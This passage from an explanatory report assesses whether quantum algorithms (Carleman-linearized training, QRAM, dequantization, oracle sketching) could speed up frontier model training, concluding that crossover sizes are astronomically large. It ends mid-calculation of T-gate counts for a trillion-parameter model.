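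Liu and colleagues prove that the running time grows as T multiplied by a polynomial in log d and 1/ε if the training is fully "dissipative", meaning that errors shrink from one step to the next. If the training is only mostly dissipative, the factor of T becomes T². Ordinary gradient descent takes time proportional to T × d, so the proposal reduces the dependence on the number of weights, d, but not on the number of steps, T. The dependence on steps remains partly because the condition number of the stacked system can be as large as 2(T+1), or about two million for a million steps. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that their method may handle precision worse than classical methods do.

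### Does the loss curve the right way?

Dropping the higher powers introduces a new error at every step, and the later steps either shrink that error or enlarge it. In the one-weight example the loss curves upwards at the reference point, and the errors stay small. Changing the loss to −½u² + ⅓u³ makes it curve downwards there, and the same second-order method breaks down:

| Training step | Upward curve: true weight | Upward curve: linearized | Downward curve: true weight | Downward curve: linearized |
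|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.425 | 0.425 | 0.525 | 0.525 |
| 5 | 0.239 | 0.228 | 0.623 | 0.582 |
| 10 | 0.127 | 0.111 | 0.733 | 0.357 |
| 20 | 0.040 | 0.031 | 0.885 | −5.393 |

In the downward case, the true weight moves toward the minimum at 1, while the linearized weight moves rapidly in the opposite direction. Moving the reference point to the minimum would make the curvature positive, but that requires already knowing the minimum, which training is meant to find.

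With many weights, full dissipation requires a small enough step size and positive curvature in every direction, because errors in a flat direction never die away. Wolf, Sakhnenko and colleagues call this requirement unnatural for typical neural networks in *A Realistic End-to-End Runtime Crossover Estimation for Quantum-Enhanced Training* (2026).

A language model's loss is exactly flat in some directions. The last layer usually scores each possible token by multiplying a list of, say, 10,000 numbers by that token's own 10,000 weights. Adding any one list of numbers to every token's weights shifts all the scores equally, which leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged because they depend only on differences between scores. If the last layer shares no weights with the rest of the network, that alone gives 10,000 directions in which the loss never changes. Weight decay, a common addition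 to training that pulls all weights gently towards zero, would make the loss curve slightly upward in these directions, but it would not remove strong negative curvature elsewhere.

Liu and colleagues checked the curvature of a real network, although it was an image-recognition network rather than a language model. They trained a ResNet with 7.45 million weights on CIFAR-100, a collection of 60,000 small pictures in 100 categories. They then pruned the network, setting the smallest 90% of its weights to zero, and continued training in steps of 2,048 pictures each. They pruned again every 100 steps to imitate reading the weights out of a quantum computer and loading them back in.

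All of this ran on classical computers. The linearized system for the network was too big to build, so Liu and colleagues used the measured curvatures to estimate how the truncation error would grow. Positive curvatures outnumbered negative ones, and the estimate fell at first. It then grew exponentially as the directions with negative curvature came to dominate it, which is why the scheme has to stop and restart every 100 steps. The network's accuracy dropped at each restart, though by less as training went on.

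The estimate is also more favorable to the method than it looks. Liu and colleagues left out every curvature smaller than 0.4 in size. Curvatures close to zero were so common that including them would have kept the estimate almost constant. They also assumed ten classical steps after each readout, followed by an upload through QRAM, a proposed quantum memory for classical data that nobody has built at a useful scale. For a larger ResNet with 103 million weights, they measured the curvatures only once, right after pruning. They expect language models to behave similarly but tested none. The experiments make it plausible that errors stay under control for short stretches of training in an image network, but the proposal would need much more than that for a frontier model.

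The polynomial's degree is another difficulty. Liu and colleagues show that it is finite if the network's nonlinear steps are polynomials, but it grows exponentially with the number of layers. In a ten-layer network that squares its values between layers and uses squared-error loss, the gradient has a degree of about 2,000. An approximation that keeps only the first few terms is good near the reference point but poor further away, which is another reason to restart often.

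### Sparse updates

The solver also needs each equation to have only a few nonzero terms, but in an ordinary neural network, changing one weight affects the gradients of many others. The Hessian of a model with 100 billion weights has 10²² entries, and the tables of higher-order derivatives are larger still.

Liu and colleagues rely on pruning to keep the equations sparse. They cite the lottery ticket hypothesis, the idea that a large network contains a much smaller one that could learn the task about as well by itself. But their exponential speedup requires the number of surviving weights to stay roughly constant as the network grows. Their experiment kept 10% of the weights, which would be 10 billion in a model of 100 billion. Keeping a fixed percentage at that level is common in machine learning, but it doesn't meet the condition because the number of surviving weights grows with the network.

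If only a small, fixed number of weights mattered, the problem might also become easy for classical computers, as Liu and colleagues acknowledge. Their main argument against a fast classical algorithm is that equations of this general type can encode any quantum computation. That argument concerns the hardest cases, and nobody has shown that training a heavily pruned network is one of them.

Calculating the coefficients also takes time. F₀ contains a gradient entry for every weight, so finding it takes time proportional to d before the quantum computer starts. Wolf and colleagues assume that a classical computer does this once for each stretch of 100 training steps. Ordinary training calculates a gradient at every step, so for very large models the quantum method could speed up training by a factor of at most about 100, however fast the solver was. Even that speedup requires all 100 steps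 to use the same batch of data. Language model training normally uses a new batch at every step, and each batch has its own coefficients.

Wolf and colleagues see one possible solution. The quantum computer could generate the coefficients as it needed them if the update rule had a compact description, perhaps because of symmetry or because each weight interacted with only a few others. They know of no such description for neural networks in general.

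### Reading out the weights

The solver leaves the trained weights as amplitudes of a quantum state. Measuring the state destroys them, so each measurement requires running the whole solver again. Liu and colleagues propose measuring repeatedly until every nonzero weight has appeared, which takes about r log r measurements for r nonzero weights. They then estimate the weights' values and signs from further measurements after random Clifford circuits, which takes a number of runs proportional to r³/ε².

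For 100 nonzero weights and an error of 1%, that formula gives ten billion runs. A better readout method could in principle reduce that to about a million. For all 100 billion weights of a large model, even the best possible method would need on the order of 10¹⁵ runs.

This removes the exponential speedup for any model that uses most of its weights. One run of the solver takes time proportional to a power of log d. Repeating it at least d times makes the total time grow slightly faster than d, while classical training time grows only as d. Better quantum hardware cannot change this, because the limit comes from how much information a measurement can yield.

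The real number of runs would be higher, because Wolf and colleagues don't count runs that fail to return the final weights. Many would fail, since the final state contains the weights at every training step, as well as all their products, and a measurement can return any of these. The method also has to restart every 100 steps, so training for a million steps would need 10,000 readouts.

Sparsity and readout together severely limit any quantum advantage. Wolf and colleagues calculate that the time for one stretch of training grows as r⁵ log d, where r is the number of nonzero weights and d is the total number of weights. The quantum algorithm keeps its advantage over classical methods as models grow only if r grows more slowly than the fifth root of d, which is about 160 for 100 billion weights. Constant factors would shift that number, but a language model with a few hundred nonzero weights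 would be useless.

*Efficient Quantum Algorithm for Robust Training* (2026) draws on the work of Liu and colleagues and on error bounds for Carleman linearization. It addresses robust training, which aims to make a network resist small, deliberate changes to its inputs.

### Search, averages and gradients

Other quantum algorithms offer quadratic speedups and place fewer conditions on the problem. Grover's search could in theory look for good weights by treating every possible setting of the weights as an item in a list. But 100 billion weights of 16 bits each have 2 to the power of 1.6 trillion possible settings, and the search could take up to about the square root of that number of steps, which is 2 to the power of 800 billion. Gradient descent finds good weights in about a million steps because it follows the slope of the loss, which Grover's search does not use.

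Amplitude estimation is a quantum method that speeds up averaging. Reducing the error of an average tenfold takes a hundred times as many random samples classically, but only about ten times as many steps with amplitude estimation. Each gradient in training is an average over a batch, but it is also a very long list of numbers. The mathematician Stefan Heinrich showed that a quantum computer has no advantage in estimating an average list when it uses fewer samples than the list has entries. A batch of 10 million tokens provides far fewer samples than the 100 billion entries a gradient can have, so the quantum method would have no advantage there. It could still help estimate a single number, such as the average loss on a test set.

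Stephen Jordan's 2005 gradient algorithm looks more promising at first. A gradient can be found by nudging each weight in turn and seeing how the loss changes, which takes d + 1 evaluations for d weights. Jordan's algorithm needs only one evaluation, made on a superposition of many nearby points. It stores the results in the angles of the complex amplitudes. A quantum Fourier transform then converts the rate at which those angles change in each direction into numbers that can be measured.

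But developers train neural networks with backpropagation, not by nudging one weight at a time. Backpropagation works backwards from the loss, calculating the effect of each layer's output once and reusing it for all the weights that feed into that layer. This takes only about twice as much arithmetic as making the prediction, so a classical computer can calculate the loss and the whole gradient with about three times the work of calculating the loss alone. Jordan's algorithm could therefore save a factor of three at most, and a quantum computer performs each operation billions of times more slowly.

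Jordan's algorithm avoids the readout problem by giving each gradient entry its own group of qubits. With 16 bits per entry, a model of 100 billion weights would need 1.6 trillion logical qubits. HHL encodes the weights in only a few dozen qubits, but nobody can extract them efficiently. This trade-off is unavoidable for any algorithm that outputs a full list of independent weights, because Holevo's theorem limits how many bits can be read from a set of qubits.

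Wolf and colleagues also cite Ryan Babbush and colleagues, who found that the overhead of error correction would probably cancel out a quadratic speedup when the classical method can run in parallel, as neural network training can.

### Proposals for transformers and sampling

Most frontier language models are transformers, networks that compare every token in a text with the others. In 2024 Naixu Guo and colleagues worked out how a fault-tolerant quantum computer could carry out a transformer's main operations. Their method starts from already trained weights, so it would run a model rather than train one.

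Sampling-based training draws many settings of the weights at random, favouring those that fit the data well, and averages their predictions instead of looking for a single best setting. Quantum computers are good at some kinds of sampling, and Wolf and colleagues mention earlier proposals to use them for Bayesian networks (models that link uncertain quantities by probabilities) and for Bayesian deep learning. The first offers a quadratic speedup. The second uses quantum linear algebra, so Aaronson's conditions apply to it as well. A quantum sampler could produce a complete set of weights in one measurement, but only if it had enough qubits to hold them all.

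Quantum computers have an exponential advantage on some learning tasks, if certain widely believed cryptographic assumptions hold. Monbroussou, Periyasamy and colleagues (2026), in *Hybrid Quantum Neural Networks*, describe one in which the correct labels depend on discrete logarithms, which underlie some encryption and which Shor's methods can compute. A quantum learner can find the pattern in labels that look random to a classical learner. Researchers designed the task to have this property, and nobody has found a similar hidden structure in ordinary text or images. Monbroussou and colleagues, most of whom work for the quantum computing company Terra Quantum, also report that standard classical methods often match or beat quantum classifiers in broad comparisons. *Quantum Deep Learning Still Needs a Quantum Leap* (2025) likewise finds that the largest theoretical advantages apply only to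 special cases, and that some other promising algorithms depend on QRAM.

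## Can a quantum computer take in the training data fast enough?

A quantum computer probably can't take in data fast enough for frontier training. Step counts for quantum algorithms usually leave out the work of loading the data. An algorithm whose number of steps grows as the logarithm of the dataset's size needs only about 43 steps for 10 trillion items, but if the machine first has to read every item, the total is more than 10 trillion steps.

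Classical training also reads every token, but reading is a tiny part of the work. In the worked example, the cluster performs 6 × 10¹¹ FLOP for each token. A quantum computer could therefore speed up training by doing less arithmetic per token, as long as it could read the tokens quickly enough.

### Feeding in 10 trillion tokens

The 10,000 H100s in the worked example process about 6.7 million tokens a second, including all the training arithmetic. No large fault-tolerant quantum computer exists, so nobody has measured how fast one can take in data. A generous assumption is one token per protected operation, at the 100,000 operations a second commonly assumed for future superconducting machines. One pass through the data would then take 10⁸ seconds, or a little over three years, while the cluster finishes the whole training run in 17 days.

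Sixty-seven such input channels running in parallel would match the cluster, so a slow input rate alone doesn't rule out the approach. Reloading the data is a bigger problem. Measurement destroys the quantum state, so an algorithm that holds the dataset in that state has to load everything again for each run. With a single channel, a million runs would take three million years.

Many quantum algorithms also need to look up data in superposition. Given a superposition of positions in the dataset, the machine has to return a superposition that pairs each position with the token stored there. In *QRAM*, Jaques and Rattew (2023) survey the circuits that can do this. A simple and efficient one works through all N positions and uses 4N − 8 T gates. With 10 trillion tokens, one look-up would need 40 trillion T gates and take almost 13 years at the same speed.

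A circuit can use fewer T gates if it fetches a whole page of neighbouring entries at once and then selects the one needed. With pages of about 800,000 tokens, a rough calculation gives 100 million T gates, or a quarter of an hour, per look-up. But the machine would need more than ten million extra logical qubits to hold the page, and an algorithm that made a million look-ups would still take about 30 years. The total number of gates also remains proportional to N, although most of them are now the easier Clifford gates.

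Jaques and Rattew prove that, with a fixed set of gates, a circuit for almost any table of N bits needs a number of gates roughly proportional to N. A table of N bits can have 2ᴺ different contents, each needing its own circuit, and there are far fewer short circuits than that. The exceptions are tables with a simple pattern, such as values that a short formula can generate, but human text has no such formula.

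HHL requires a list of numbers to be written into the amplitudes of a quantum state. This step, called state preparation, uses much the same techniques and faces the same obstacle.

### Quantum random-access memory

QRAM is a proposed way around this overhead. It would be a separate device, like the memory chips in an ordinary computer, that quickly performs look-ups in superposition. The leading design is the bucket brigade, which Vittorio Giovannetti, Seth Lloyd and Lorenzo Maccone introduced in 2008. It is a branching tree of switches, called routers, with the memory cells at the bottom.

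A memory with eight cells has three levels of routers. To look up cell 101 (in binary), the device sends in the address one bit at a time. The first bit, 1, stops at the top router and sets it to "right". The second bit, 0, turns right at the top and sets the next router to "left". The third bit, 1, goes right, then left, and sets the router it reaches to "right". Another qubit, the bus, follows this path to the cell, picks up the stored bit and comes back. The address bits then leave in reverse order, which returns every router to its waiting state. When the address is a superposition, the router settings are too, and the bus picks up all the requested bits in one trip.

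For 10 trillion cells, the tree has 44 levels, and look-up time grows with the number of levels rather than the number of cells. Errors also grow slowly, because a fault on one branch hardly affects addresses that use other branches. If each component fails with probability p, a query's chance of error is roughly p times the square of the number of levels. To keep that below 1 in 1,000, components would have to fail no more than about 5 times in 10 million. Physical two-qubit gates on Helios fail about 1,500 times as often. The tree would also need 10 trillion routers.

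### Who operates the routers?

A classical memory chip saves energy by leaving the unused branches of its circuitry idle. Jaques and Rattew point out that a quantum memory with external controls cannot do that. Measuring which routers a query is using would collapse the superposition, so the controller has to send a pulse to every router on every query. The look-up may be quick, because the pulses can go out in parallel, but the total work is still proportional to the size of the memory.

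That leads to their main objection, that the classical hardware needed to control the routers could work on the original problem instead. The amount of hardware grows in proportion to the number of routers. If one simple processor could handle a thousand routers, a memory of 10 trillion cells would need ten billion processors. That is roughly the number of arithmetic cores in 600,000 H100s, which is close to the size of the largest AI data centre.

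Jaques and Rattew work this out for a broad class of linear algebra problems, in which the computer applies a polynomial of a large matrix to a list of numbers. For a polynomial of degree k, any general quantum algorithm needs on the order of k QRAM queries, while a classical computer needs about k multiplications by the matrix. If the classical computer has one processor for every stored entry, each multiplication takes about as long as a QRAM query, so the quantum computer has no speed advantage.

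The result depends somewhat on wiring. If wire length matters but signal delays don't, the quantum computer could have an advantage of up to the square root of the number of stored entries for sparse matrices, but none for dense matrices, like those in most neural network layers. At still larger scales, signals take noticeable time to cross either machine, and the advantage for sparse matrices disappears.

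Error correction strengthens the objection, since each protected router also needs classical hardware to interpret its error checks. A memory whose cells hold quantum states could also store ordinary bits, so the same limitations apply to it, as *From Bits to Qubits* (2026) observes.

The argument is weaker for small memories. Jaques and Rattew accept that QRAM of up to about a billion bits might overcome these difficulties, and that look-up circuits are already useful in chemistry and code-breaking, where the tables are much smaller. But a training set of 10 trillion tokens, at 17 bits each, takes up about 170 trillion bits. Jaques and Rattew also leave open whether some machine learning could tolerate a noisy memory without error correction, since language models still work reasonably well with their weights rounded to a few bits.

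### A memory that runs by itself

The opportunity-cost argument fails if the memory needs no outside control during a query. Jaques and Rattew call such a device passive, and considered a cheap, scalable version unlikely with the designs they examined. Jain, Dalzell and Hann, who work at Amazon's quantum computing centre, published a blueprint for one in *Scalable Passive QRAM* (October 2026). They agree that the resources now needed to load data make big-data applications "essentially dead on arrival".

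In their design, the manufacturer builds all the interactions between qubits into the device. The controller sets the address and excites one "start" qubit. The excitation then travels through the tree without further control, and the answer is ready at a known time. The number of qubits the controller handles and the energy per query both grow only in proportion to log N. Jaques and Rattew had proved that the combined strength of the interactions must grow with the size of the memory. The design meets this requirement, but it consumes little energy because few excitations move through it.

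Jain and colleagues estimate that a device built on a 300-millimetre silicon wafer, the largest used in industry, could conceivably hold about 500 megabytes. The token dataset would fill about 40,000 wafers. The researchers have not built the device, and they leave open how to lay out its qubits and make the long-range connections it needs. Trapped ions and neutral atoms suit the design less well, because holding each particle in place takes energy.

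The memory's output would also be noisy, while the rest of the computation runs on protected logical qubits. *Oracle Distillation* (2026) describes a way to connect the two. The machine queries the noisy memory many times, distils the results into one clean state and uses that state to perform a protected look-up. This requires little quantum work, but Jain and colleagues point out that a classical computer must update the memory during the procedure, with work at least proportional to N. They conclude that they have not yet fully justified the usual assumption that QRAM requires few resources.

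Xu, Hann and colleagues (2026), in *Error-Corrected QRAM Queries with One-Fault-Tolerant CSWAP Gates*, try to make the routers themselves more reliable. One of their two methods finds and corrects errors by looking for patterns of router states that a valid query can't produce, such as an active router below a waiting one. In simulations, this made the protected parts of the tree fail much less often, though errors at its edges remained harder to fix. The amount of hardware needed still grows in proportion to the size of the memory.

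Experiments are at a much earlier stage. Shen, Ji and colleagues (2025), in *Experimental realization of the bucket-brigade quantum random access memory*, carried out the full query cycle on a superconducting processor at Zhejiang University, with memories of four and eight classical bits. With four bits, the fidelity of a query averaged 0.69 for a single address and 0.60 for a superposition of all four. Discarding runs in which a router showed an error raised these to 0.80 and 0.75. The best fidelity with eight bits was 0.604.

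Tests on the eight-bit memory did confirm that errors stay local. When the team added errors to a router on the path in use, fidelity fell about 12 times as fast as when they added them elsewhere. They also simulated trees of up to nine levels to see how much lower gate errors would have to be as the trees grew. If that trend held up to 44 levels, gate errors would need to be about 1,400 times lower than for three levels to keep the same fidelity.

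In *Demonstrating Coherent Quantum Routers for Bucket-Brigade Quantum Random Access Memory*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) tested the routers on ten superconducting qubits, without a full memory. A single router reached 95.7% fidelity and a two-level network reached 82.4%, both after the team discarded some faulty runs.

### Loading one example at a time

Quantum neural networks, which are circuits with adjustable gates, don't need QRAM. Kerenidis (2026) explains in *Scalable Quantum Machine Learning* that these networks take in one data point at a time, as classical training can. One standard scheme loads a list of n numbers with n − 1 gates, many of which can run in parallel if any two of the machine's qubits can interact.

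However, the machine has to load the same data point many times. Kerenidis's improved training method needs 4kn different circuits for each gradient step, where k is the number of particles the circuit simulates. If k is 100, as he proposes, and n is 400, that makes 160,000 circuits. Each circuit has to load the data again, and the machine has to run each one repeatedly to average out the randomness of measurement.

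### Giving the classical computer the same access

Even with a perfect QRAM, some exponential speedups disappear in a fair comparison. The best-known example is a quantum algorithm for recommending products, which Iordanis Kerenidis and Anupam Prakash published in 2016. It works on a table with one row per customer and one column per product, where most entries are unknown. It assumes that a few underlying tastes explain most preferences, or in mathematical terms, that the table is close to low rank. The algorithm prepares a quantum state whose amplitudes represent one customer's likely preferences, then measures it to choose a product. One measurement gives a useful answer, so there is no readout problem, and the running time grows only with the logarithm of the table's dimensions.

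Ewin Tang showed in 2018 that a classical algorithm could do nearly the same. The quantum algorithm needs the table stored in a special data structure first, and Tang noticed that this structure helps classical computers too. Suppose a row contains the numbers 3 and 4. Measuring a quantum state with amplitudes in that proportion gives the first entry with probability 9/25 and the second with probability 16/25. A classical computer can draw entries with the same probabilities if it stores the sums of the squares in a tree and chooses branches at random, weighted by those sums.

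Tang's algorithm uses such draws to pick out a small number of important rows and columns. These form a small table with nearly the same main patterns as the full one, so the computer can analyse it directly and then draw a recommendation. The size of the small table depends on the number of underlying tastes and the accuracy required, and hardly at all on the number of customers. Tang's result reduced the quantum speedup from exponential to polynomial, which researchers call dequantization. Tang and others extended the approach to principal component analysis (finding the main directions in which data varies) and to other low-rank problems.

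Dequantization works mainly for matrices that are close to low rank, but it also works for sparse matrices if the polynomial in the calculation has a fixed, low degree. It does not cover sparse linear systems in general, where HHL probably keeps its exponential advantage. It also does not rule out the proposal by Liu and colleagues for training neural networks, because that proposal's equations are sparse and would need a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of training steps.

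The remaining polynomial gaps can be large. For a polynomial of degree k, the quantum method needs on the order of k queries, while Jaques and Rattew give k⁹ for the leading dequantized methods. At k = 10, that is ten compared with a billion, ignoring constant factors. Jaques and Rattew note that many quantum algorithms keep at least a fourth-power advantage, which would be enough for even early fault-tolerant machines to benefit if QRAM needed few resources. By the opportunity-cost argument, these advantages also disappear if the QRAM is actively controlled.

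Kerenidis is more favourable to quantum computing. He argues that beating dequantized algorithms is the wrong test, because they seem slower in practice than ordinary classical methods that read the whole matrix. That is reasonable, although the ordinary methods are also the ones that Jaques and Rattew would run on the control hardware. Kerenidis accepts that proving a practical advantage will require both fast fault-tolerant machines and an efficient QRAM.

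### Quantum oracle sketching

A newer method, called quantum oracle sketching, avoids storing the data at all. A group including researchers from Caltech, MIT and Google describes it in *Exponential quantum advantage in processing massive classical data* (Zhao, Zlokapa and colleagues, 2026). They prove that a small quantum computer can solve certain data-processing problems for which any classical computer would need exponentially more memory, given the same amount of data.

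The simplest version deals with N items, each labelled 0 or 1. Many quantum algorithms need an operation that reverses the sign of the amplitude of every item labelled 1, which normally means looking up all the labels in superposition. Quantum oracle sketching builds this operation from random examples as they arrive. Examples labelled 0 change nothing, but for each example labelled 1, the machine rotates that item's amplitude by a small angle and then discards the example.

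Suppose there are 1,000 items and the machine sees 100,000 examples. Each item turns up about 100 times, so the machine rotates by 1.8 degrees each time. The rotations for an item labelled 1 add up to about 180 degrees, which reverses its sign. The result is approximate because some items turn up 90 times and others 110. Zhao and colleagues prove that the error shrinks in proportion to N/M, where N is the number of items and M is the number of examples.

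Each use of the operation needs fresh examples, and the more often an algorithm uses it, the more accurate each use must be. The number of examples therefore grows as NQ²/ε for Q uses and a total error of ε. Zhao and colleagues extend the method to lists and sparse matrices, run quantum linear algebra on the result and take random measurements of the final state. They use these measurements to build a small classical model that can classify new examples.

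The advantage is in memory, as a comparison for data of size N shows.

| Machine | Memory | Examples needed | Running time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quantum oracle sketching | A power of log N | About N | About N |
| Classical, with enough memory for the data | About N | About N | About N, with faster steps |
| Classical, with memory below N⁰·⁹⁹, when the data keeps changing | Below N⁰·⁹⁹ | More than any power of N | More than any power of N |

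A classical machine is limited by its memory. In the hardest problems, each useful fact is spread over several blocks of about N examples, so the machine has to carry partial information from one block to the next. With too little memory, it loses most of that information. Zhao and colleagues call the quantum advantage unconditional because their proof doesn't depend on any unproven conjecture about how hard a computation is. The proof does depend on specially constructed datasets. It shows that no classical method with so little memory can handle every dataset the quantum method can, but not that any particular real dataset is hard.

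For real data, the evidence comes from classical simulations. Zhao and colleagues classified film reviews as positive or negative and analysed measurements of gene activity in single cells. They estimate that fewer than 60 logical qubits would match classical algorithms that used 10,000 to a million times as many stored numbers. The full circuits were too deep to simulate, so they predicted the quantum performance from the method's mathematical guarantees. They compared the method with general-purpose classical ones and left those tailored to each dataset for later work. Even a million times 60 is only 60 million numbers, which take up 240 megabytes at 32 bits each and would fit in any laptop's memory.

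A frontier training cluster has far more memory than its training data requires. The 10 trillion tokens take up about 21 terabytes, while 10,000 H100s with 80 gigabytes each have 800 terabytes in total. That puts the cluster in the second row of the table, where Zhao and colleagues say classical machines have a comparable running time and may be faster in practice.

The quantum method would also be slow on a dataset of that size. With N at 10 trillion, ten uses of the operation and a total error of 0.1, the formula gives 10¹⁶ examples. Processing them at one example per protected operation and 100,000 operations a second would take about 3,000 years. Zhao and colleagues expect that the machine could run many of the rotations in parallel, but have not yet worked out the circuit-level running time.

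The proofs by Zhao and colleagues cover linear systems, a simple kind of classifier and principal component analysis, none of which involves training a neural network with many layers. The small classical model the method produces is enough for a simple classifier, but it could not hold 100 billion independent weights. The team expects similar advantages in large-scale optimization, which might be closer to neural network training, but has not shown any. The method looks more useful where data arrives too fast to store, as in particle colliders and sky surveys.

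## At what size would quantum training overtake classical chips?

The most detailed estimate so far puts the crossover point above 10²⁰ parameters and 10¹⁹ seconds. That is at least a hundred million times the size of a trillion-parameter model, and more than 20 times the age of the universe. The estimate covers one quantum algorithm under one set of assumptions, some far too pessimistic about the quantum computer and others far too optimistic. Correcting the biggest errors in both directions shortens the time enormously but leaves the size roughly unchanged.

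### Break-even times for smaller speedups

Most quantum algorithms proposed for machine learning offer a quadratic speedup or something close to it. Babbush, McClean and colleagues (2020), in *Focus beyond quadratic speedups for error-corrected quantum advantage*, worked out how long such an algorithm must run before it catches up with a classical one. Suppose the quantum computer calls some subroutine M times, and the classical computer has to call its own version Mᵏ times, where k is 2 for a quadratic speedup, 3 for a cubic one and so on. The two finish together after:

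break-even time = t_Q × (S × t_Q / t_C)^(1/(k−1))

Here t_Q and t_C are the times for one quantum and one classical call, and S is the classical speedup from sharing the work among many processors. With a quadratic quantum speedup, the break-even time is proportional to S and to the square of t_Q.

Babbush and colleagues at Google assumed a superconducting machine with a surface code of size 30 and one correction cycle per microsecond. They counted Toffoli gates, which flip one qubit if two others are both 1 and take about as much work as four T gates. Each Toffoli gate takes 170 microseconds, so a subroutine with only 100 of them, about the smallest they could imagine being useful, takes 17 milliseconds. They assumed that an ordinary processor core does the work of one Toffoli gate per clock cycle, so it finishes the same subroutine in 33 nanoseconds. This assumption favours the quantum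 computer, because many operations that a core does in one cycle would need thousands of Toffoli gates.

| Speedup | Against one core | Classical side 1,000 times faster | Classical side a million times faster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | 2.4 hours | 100 days | 280 years |
| Cubic | 12 seconds | 6.4 minutes | 3.4 hours |
| Quartic (fourth power) | 1.4 seconds | 14 seconds | 2.3 minutes |

The 2.4 hours in the first row is misleading, since error correction alone would probably occupy thousands of classical cores. If 3,000 of those cores worked on the problem instead, the break-even time would be roughly a year. For a more realistic subroutine, simulated annealing (an optimization method based on random changes), Babbush and colleagues found a break-even time of 320 days against one core and 880,000 years against classical hardware a million times faster. Neural network training can be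 split efficiently among many chips, so the right-hand column is the relevant one.

*Disentangling Hype from Practicality* (Hoefler, Häner and Troyer, 2023) compared a much larger, hypothetical quantum computer with a single classical chip. The quantum computer has 10,000 logical qubits, performs a protected operation on all of them every 10 microseconds and lets any two interact. No known error-correcting code allows all of this at that size without a slowdown of at least a factor of 100. The classical chip has as many transistors as Nvidia's A100, the predecessor of the H100, arranged for the task at hand. It does 550 trillion 16-bit multiplications a second. The quantum computer does 10,500, because each multiplication occupies a group of about 470 logical qubits for 2 milliseconds, and most of those qubits produce the helper states.

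Hoefler and colleagues then calculated how much work each call could involve if the quantum computer had to overtake a classical chip within 10⁶ seconds, or about 12 days. A quadratic speedup allows only a fifth of one multiplication per call, a cubic speedup about 46,000 multiplications, and a quartic speedup 2.8 million. By their formula, a quadratic speedup would take 58 days to break even with one multiplication per call, and about 160 years with a thousand. They list many current approaches to training machine learning models among the applications that will not benefit from today's quantum algorithms in the foreseeable future.

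Hardware and codes have improved since these estimates. Google's Willow runs its correction cycles at about the speed that Babbush and colleagues assumed. Better qubits would allow smaller codes, and halving the code size would halve the time per gate and cut the quadratic break-even time to a quarter. In 2024 Craig Gidney, Noah Shutty and Cody Jones proposed magic state cultivation, a way to prepare the helper states for T gates with about as much work as a Clifford gate. Babbush and colleagues had already calculated that with gates 100 times faster, and the classical side sped up 1,000-fold, the tiny subroutine would break even in 15 minutes but simulated annealing would still need 32 days. Gates 1,000 times faster, which they thought would require a significant breakthrough, would reduce that to under eight hours. Trapped ions, even with an ambitious cycle time, would be about 100 times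 slower than superconducting qubits, which makes a quadratic break-even time 10,000 times longer.

Better hardware could therefore rescue some quadratic speedups, although probably not those that compete with a large GPU cluster.

### Pricing a whole training method

An exponential speedup could make up for even a very slow quantum computer, and Liu and colleagues' training algorithm might provide one. Wolf and colleagues estimated how long the algorithm would take from start to finish on a ResNet image network, with batches of 2,048 images and a window of 100 training steps, after which the quantum computer has to stop and restart. They assumed that errors shrink from step to step, as the algorithm requires, and kept only powers of the weights up to the third.

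Wolf and colleagues estimated the classical running time by counting FLOP and dividing by 10⁹ per second, and the quantum running time by counting T gates and allowing 10 nanoseconds for each. Both speeds come from *Towards identifying possible fault-tolerant advantage of quantum linear system algorithms* (Tu and colleagues, 2025), which estimated the resources that HHL would need on superconducting hardware. That study found a crossover at matrices with between 2³³ and 2⁴⁸ rows (about 9 billion to 280 trillion) and a running time of about 10⁶ seconds, but it left out data loading and readout, which Wolf and colleagues added.

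They made three comparisons, each including more of the work. The results here are for a network with 100 nonzero weights.

| Work included | Classical method | Crossover size | Crossover time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Solving the linear equations once | Conjugate gradients on the same equations | About 10³ parameters | About 10⁹ seconds |
| Solving, plus input and readout | Conjugate gradients on the same equations | About 10⁶ parameters | About 10¹⁹ seconds |
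| The whole pipeline | Ordinary gradient descent | Above 10²⁰ parameters | Above 10¹⁹ seconds |

The paper gives two versions of the last result. One passage gives 10²¹ parameters and more than 10²⁰ seconds, while the summary and conclusion give the lower figures in the table. Recalculating from the formulas gives about 10²¹ parameters and 1.8 × 10²⁰ seconds, which matches the passage rather than the table.

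The crossover at 1,000 parameters applies only if the classical computer also trains by linearization, which nobody would choose to do. Linearization turns a network of 1,000 weights into a system with about 10¹¹ unknowns, and both computers would need about the same time to solve it, decades or more. Ordinary gradient descent skips the linearization and performs the same 100 steps with 1.8 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Even the slow processor in this model would finish in three minutes, and an H100 would take less than a millisecond.

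The jump from 10⁹ to 10¹⁹ seconds comes from readout, which requires running the solver about 10¹⁰ times. With 10,000 nonzero weights, the second crossover moves to about 10⁸ parameters and 10²⁹ seconds. If a tenth of all the weights stay nonzero, as in the experiment by Liu and colleagues, neither the second comparison nor the third has a crossover.

### Why the advantage levels off

The third comparison adds the classical gradient calculation that comes before each window and limits the speedup to about 100. Write g for the time the gradient takes per weight and d for the number of weights. For a window of 100 steps:

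quantum pipeline = g × d + solver and readout time

ordinary training ≈ 100 × g × d

Solver and readout time grows only with the logarithm of d if the number of nonzero weights stays fixed. In a large enough model, the gradient therefore takes up most of the time, and both totals grow in proportion to d.

With 100 steps per window, the quantum pipeline can be at most 100 times faster than the classical method, and it approaches that limit slowly. By the same formulas, the two methods tie at about 10²¹ parameters, and the quantum pipeline is 50 times faster only at about 10²³. Wolf and colleagues suggest that beyond the crossover the method might save a few orders of magnitude in computing time, but a 100-fold speedup saves only two.

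A longer window would raise the limit on the speedup but make the equations harder to solve, because their condition number grows with the number of steps. The running time of the solver used in the estimate grows with the square of the condition number. A window of 1,000 steps instead of 100 could in principle give a 1,000-fold speedup, but the solver would take about 100 times as long, and the crossover would move to a model roughly ten times larger. The linearization would also have to stay accurate for ten times as many steps.

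### A trillion parameters, step by step

The formulas in Wolf and colleagues' paper can also give running times for a model of a more familiar size, though the paper does not report the ones calculated here. The calculation assumes 10¹² parameters, 100 nonzero weights, 100 steps and errors of 1% in both the solver and the readout.

The condition number is 2 × 101 = 202. Each row of the system has about 3 × 100² = 30,000 nonzero entries. The solver breaks its work into elementary simulation steps, and their number is:

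√(320/3) × π × 202² × 30,000 / 0.01² ≈ 4.0 × 10¹⁴

The system has about 10³⁸ unknowns, whose base-2 logarithm is about 126. Each simulation step then takes:

18 × 126 + 90 × 7 + 15 ≈ 2,900 T gates

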